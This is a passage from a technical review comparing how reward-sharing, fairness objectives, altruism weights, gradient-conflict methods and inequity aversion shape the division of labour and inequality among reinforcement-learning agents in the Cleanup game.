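Xu and colleagues describe this group in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov Games* (February 2026). They trained seven agents, each with its own networks and an 11 × 11 view of the map. Cleaning carried no penalty, and episodes lasted only 100 steps.

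Agents that learned from the group's total return ate about 40 apples an episode between them. As noted in the section on metrics, only two of these agents harvested, and the Gini coefficient of apples eaten was close to 0.8. It would have been 0.71 if the two had eaten equally, so one of them probably ate most of the apples.

Agents trained on proportional fairness, the sum of the logarithms of the returns, ate about 120 apples, or 17 each, and shared them fairly evenly. The group trained to maximize total reward ate only about 40. Since 120 apples would also have scored higher on the total-reward objective, the learning process caused the low total, as it did for the pairs that Wei and colleagues trained on the group's average.

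Xu and colleagues blame the shared reward total, which gives agents credit for things they didn't do. When agent 2 picks an apple, agent 5 receives the same reward whether it is cleaning, walking or standing still. The learning algorithm then makes agent 5 more likely to repeat whatever it was doing. After enough of these coincidences, agent 5 settles into a fixed role that may not help anyone.

Proportional fairness reduces this problem because, like the α-fair method in the previous section, it gives agents with low expected returns more weight in the training update. An agent that rarely eats therefore gets a strong training signal when it does, which the harvesters' apples no longer outweigh.

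Both methods also assume positive rewards, which is only a mild restriction when cleaning is free.

### Full and partial altruism

Xu and colleagues also varied how much each agent cared about the others. Write k for the altruism weight and R_i for agent i's expected return. Agent i then maximises

log R_i + k × (sum of log R_j over all other agents j)

When k is 0, agents are selfish. When k is 1, they all have the same objective, as in the comparison above.

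A two-player game shows that cooperation doesn't require full altruism. Suppose two cooperators get 3 each, while a player who exploits a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the other with 1. Exploitation raises the logarithm of the exploiter's reward by log(4/3), about 0.29, and lowers the logarithm of the other player's by log 3, about 1.10. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if k is at least 0.29 / 1.10, or about 0.26. Xu and colleagues prove that this threshold never exceeds 1 in two-player dilemmas of this kind.

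In Cleanup, full altruism did worse than partial altruism. With the more stable of two learning algorithms, the group with k = 0.7 ate the most apples. Agents with k = 0.2 ate fewer, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the agents being too selfish to coordinate the cleaning. The fully altruistic group ate the fewest and was the least equal, although the Gini coefficient stayed between about 0.05 and 0.2 at every setting. The other algorithm did best at k = 0.5, but its results varied too much during training to be reliable.

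The likely reason is that a fully altruistic agent still receives a lot of reward unrelated to its own actions, even after the logarithm shrinks the harvesters' share. An agent that gives extra weight to its own return has a clearer reason to pick apples.

These results are suggestive but not strong. Xu and colleagues don't report how many separate training runs each curve is based on, and they acknowledge that the more stable algorithm is no longer proven to improve once they change its update in this way. They limited episodes to 100 steps to study how starting positions affect learning. A walk to the river and back takes up a large part of that time, which makes switching roles less worthwhile. Apples were also plentiful for seven agents, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when food is scarce.

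They tried the plain total only with no self-interest mixed in, so their experiment can't show whether adding a little would have rescued that group too. An older experiment suggests it might have.

### Partly shared rewards

Before any of these experiments, Hughes and colleagues warned against training agents on group reward because of the "lazy agent problem", in which an agent learns to do little because it already receives reward from the work of others. Many researchers nevertheless treated full reward sharing as the best case for a cooperative group.

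In *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023) tested that assumption with six agents in 1,000-step episodes. They split the agents into three teams of two and gave each agent a mixture of its own reward, its team's average and the whole group's average. They tried 21 mixtures, with eight training runs for each.

When every agent learned only from the group's average reward, a typical run ended with four cleaners and two pickers. The pickers collected just over 700 apples each, and the average return was 230. When each agent learned from a mixture of 20 per cent its own reward and 80 per cent the group's average, a typical run had two cleaners and four pickers, and the average return rose 33 per cent to 306. In the run that Radke and colleagues plotted, the four pickers collected about 600 apples each, which would give an average of 400 across all six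 agents, so some of the other runs probably did much worse.

The agents here clearly clean too much, even without a minimum-reward objective. The group's average reward is higher with two cleaners than with four, so the objective ranks the outcomes sensibly. Radke and colleagues describe the four-cleaner arrangement as a local minimum. Each cleaner already receives a steady reward from the two pickers' work, so it has little incentive to learn to pick.

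A small amount of self-interest changes the reward signal substantially. With full sharing among six agents, each agent gets 1/6, or 0.17, for any apple, whoever picks it. With the 20 per cent mixture, an agent gets 0.2 + 0.8/6, or 0.33, for an apple it picks and 0.13 for one that another agent picks. Its own apples are therefore worth two and a half times as much to it as the others, so it can learn that picking them increases its reward.

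More self-interest can lower returns. Completely selfish agents had the lowest returns of all 21 groups. Agents trained on 20 per cent their own reward and 80 per cent their team's average reward did about as well as the best group, with an average return of 299. In two of their three teams, one agent cleaned and the other picked, while the third team only picked. When agents were trained on 40 per cent their own reward, only one team had a full-time cleaner, and the average return fell to 250.

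Radke and colleagues calculate the equality scores in this experiment from rewards after sharing. Full sharing gives every agent the same reward by definition, so equality is a perfect 1.00 even though four of the six agents hardly ate. If equality were calculated from apples eaten, it would be about 0.33 with two equal pickers and 0.67 with four.

### Why larger groups learn badly from a shared reward

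In *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023) looked for the cause by varying the size of a group whose members share everything. In Cleanup, groups of two and four did best, with half the agents cleaning and half picking. In a group of three, two cleaned and only one picked. In a group of six, three cleaned, but two of them worked on the same stretch of river, so the extra cleaner added few apples.

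The six agents in the earlier study also shared everything, and four of them usually cleaned. The exact split can therefore differ between experiments with the same objective and number of agents.

Radke and colleagues argue that sharing reward both helps and harms learning. A cleaner receives reward whenever a teammate eats, so it can learn that cleaning is worthwhile. But as the team grows, the average reward depends less on any one agent, which makes learning harder. They prove that the information the shared reward gives about the team's actions falls to zero as the team grows without limit.

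They demonstrated both effects in a game with four places, where an agent has to visit one place before any agent can collect a reward at another. A single agent reached only 25 per cent of the best possible score, because visiting the first place gave it no direct reward. A pair reached 67 per cent, and larger teams reached a smaller share of their own best possible score than the pair did.

In Cleanup, some of the decline with group size may have occurred simply because the larger groups shared the same orchard. Each agent's share of the harvest could shrink even if the agents learned equally well.

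### Adjusting updates that conflict

Kim and Sycara's method, FCGrad (August 2025), also combines an agent's own return with the group's average return, but it treats the two differently when they conflict. For each return, it calculates a gradient, the direction of change in the network's parameters that raises that return fastest. The gradients conflict if a small step along one would lower the other return.

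Kim and Sycara use three rules:

- If the gradients don't conflict, the agent follows a weighted sum of them. In Cleanup the group's average has a weight of 70 per cent.
- If they conflict and the agent's own return is below the group's average, the agent follows its own gradient, minus the part that would lower the average.
- If they conflict and the agent's own return is above the average, it follows the group's gradient, minus the part that would lower its own return.

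For an agent below the average, the adjusted direction is

g_own − (g_own · g_group / |g_group|²) × g_group

where the dot stands for the inner product. Take a network with only two parameters, a group gradient of (1, 0) and an own gradient of (−1, 2). The inner product is −1, so the gradients conflict. The formula gives (0, 2), which still raises the agent's own return and leaves the group's average unchanged. A cleaner that earns little can thus learn to eat more, as long as this doesn't reduce the average.

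Kim and Sycara prove that neither an agent's return nor the average return falls if the steps are small enough, and that the gap between them closes if conflicts keep recurring. They admit that conflicts may not recur in practice. The first proof also covers only one agent's update at a time, whereas all the agents change together in training. Closing the gap doesn't guarantee a good outcome either, because when all ten agents clean, each one's return equals the average.

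The experiment used four agents with fixed starting positions, agents 0 and 1 near the waste and agents 2 and 3 near the orchard. When the agents learned only from the group's average reward, agent 3 took most of the apples and agent 0 mainly cleaned. Starting position clearly influenced these roles but didn't fully determine them, because agent 2 also started near the orchard and did not get an equal share of the apples.

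This split was unequal but not obviously wasteful, since the group's average return was about as high as under FCGrad. The group that Xu and colleagues trained on the total, by contrast, had a large shortfall. Under FCGrad, all four agents had fairly similar returns. FCGrad also had the best minimum return, which Kim and Sycara show only as a curve, but they give numbers for two measures of inequality, averaged over four runs. One of these, Jain's index, is 1 when all returns are equal and 0.25 when one of four agents has everything.

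| What the agents learned from | Gini coefficient | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|
| Group average only | 0.558 | 0.432 |
| Own return with inequity aversion | 0.536 | 0.497 |
| Own return only | 0.522 | 0.515 |
| Both, with an equal mixture of two adjusted gradients (PCGrad) | 0.469 | 0.572 |
| Both, with an adjustment towards stable group outcomes (AgA) | 0.331 | 0.723 |
| Both, with fixed weights of 70 and 30 per cent | 0.266 | 0.801 |
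| Both, with FCGrad | 0.223 | 0.835 |

Most of the improvement came from mixing the two returns. A fixed mixture without a rule for conflicts cut the Gini coefficient from 0.558 to 0.266, and FCGrad lowered it only a little further. With four runs per method, that further reduction could be due to chance. The result fits the experiment with partly shared rewards, where 20 per cent self-interest was enough to change the roles.

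The figures for the groups trained on own return and on inequity aversion describe how the agents divided a very small harvest. These figures mean little, because those groups never learned to play the game well.

### Guilt and envy

Inequity aversion is the older approach. Hughes and colleagues took it from a 1999 model of human behaviour by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. Agent i receives its own reward minus two penalties:

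r_i − α / (N − 1) × (sum of max(r_j − r_i, 0) over other agents) − β / (N − 1) × (sum of max(r_i − r_j, 0) over other agents)

The α term penalises an agent for being behind others and the β term penalises it for being ahead, which Hughes and colleagues compare to envy and guilt respectively. They got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

Agents in Cleanup rarely eat on the same step, so the comparison uses a running total of each agent's recent rewards, which goes up by 1 with each apple and then fades. Because each apple counts for many steps, the guilt penalty is stronger than its coefficient of 0.05 suggests. If the total fades by 2.5 per cent a step, one apple's contributions over the following steps add up to 40. If no other agent is eating, the agent that ate the apple receives a total guilt penalty of 0.05 × 40 = 2, which is twice the reward from the apple.

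An agent that receives this penalty can reduce it by helping the others to eat, most quickly by cleaning the river. Guilt therefore raised both cleaning and total return in the groups of five described in the first section. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty, the benefit disappeared. Without the delay, the penalty starts as soon as an agent gets ahead, before free-riding reduces the agent's own reward by letting the apples run out.

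Envy did not increase cleaning. An envious agent can reduce its envy penalty by firing the penalty beam at agents with more reward, but losing 50 points does not teach an eater that cleaning would help. Punishing others this way worked well in Harvest because agents there only have to stop overpicking. A single envious agent in a group of five could keep the others from stripping the orchard, although the fines removed a lot of reward.

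Guilt works only if nearly the whole group has it, because agents without guilt exploit the rest. It could also, in principle, keep a group in the all-cleaning collapse. If one agent left for the orchard while all the others cleaned, it would be the only one eating. With the numbers above, its guilt over each apple would outweigh the reward, so it would do better to go back to the river. The groups that Hughes and colleagues trained did not collapse this way, possibly because several agents were already eating while they learned.

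Later results for inequity-averse agents have been less encouraging. In the four-agent comparison above, Kim and Sycara found that these agents failed to learn Cleanup effectively, and attributed the failure to the method's heavy reliance on individual reward. In Jiang and Lu's scheduling task, such agents left the shared resource empty more than a quarter of the time. Neither experiment repeats the original. Kim and Sycara's agents had fixed starting positions and a different learning algorithm, so their failure may come from those changes rather than from guilt.

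### Who ends up cleaning

The next table lists the division of labour that each study reports.

| What the agents learned from | Study | Agents | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own return | Radke and colleagues | 6 | Poor harvest, lowest average of all mixtures |
| Group total | Xu and colleagues | 7 | Two eat, five clean or do nothing |
| Group average | Radke and colleagues | 6 | Two eat, four clean |
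| Group average | Kim and Sycara | 4 | One takes most apples, one mostly cleans |
| 20% own return, 80% group average | Radke and colleagues | 6 | Four eat, two clean |
| Own return and group average, with FCGrad | Kim and Sycara | 4 | All four eat similar amounts |
| Proportional fairness | Xu and colleagues | 7 | All seven eat similar amounts |
| Own return with guilt | Hughes and colleagues | 5 | Two do much of the cleaning |

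Training agents on the group's total or average reward led to lopsided roles in all three studies that tried it. Two of the three groups also missed much of the harvest they could have had. The exception had only four agents, which fits the idea that shared rewards become harder to learn from as groups grow, but this evidence is weak because the studies differ in many other ways.

No group in the table ended with every agent cleaning. As the theory section showed, that state is not an equilibrium when agents share the total reward.

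The even outcomes are harder to interpret because neither Xu and colleagues nor Kim and Sycara report how much each agent cleaned. When all agents eat similar amounts, they probably share the cleaning as well. They might take turns or all clean together for a while, or some agents might clean more and still eat as much as the others.

The objectives should not be ranked by their returns across studies, because the experimental setups differed. The proportionally fair group ate about 0.17 apples per agent per step, less than the 0.23 or so eaten by the six agents with too many cleaners. But the fair group had 100-step episodes, in which agents spend a larger share of their time getting into position, and it trained for 300,000 steps, compared with 160 million for the six agents. The growth rate of apples and the agents' starting positions also varied between studies.

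Cleaning was also free in all of these games, unlike in the version that Gallego used for written programs.
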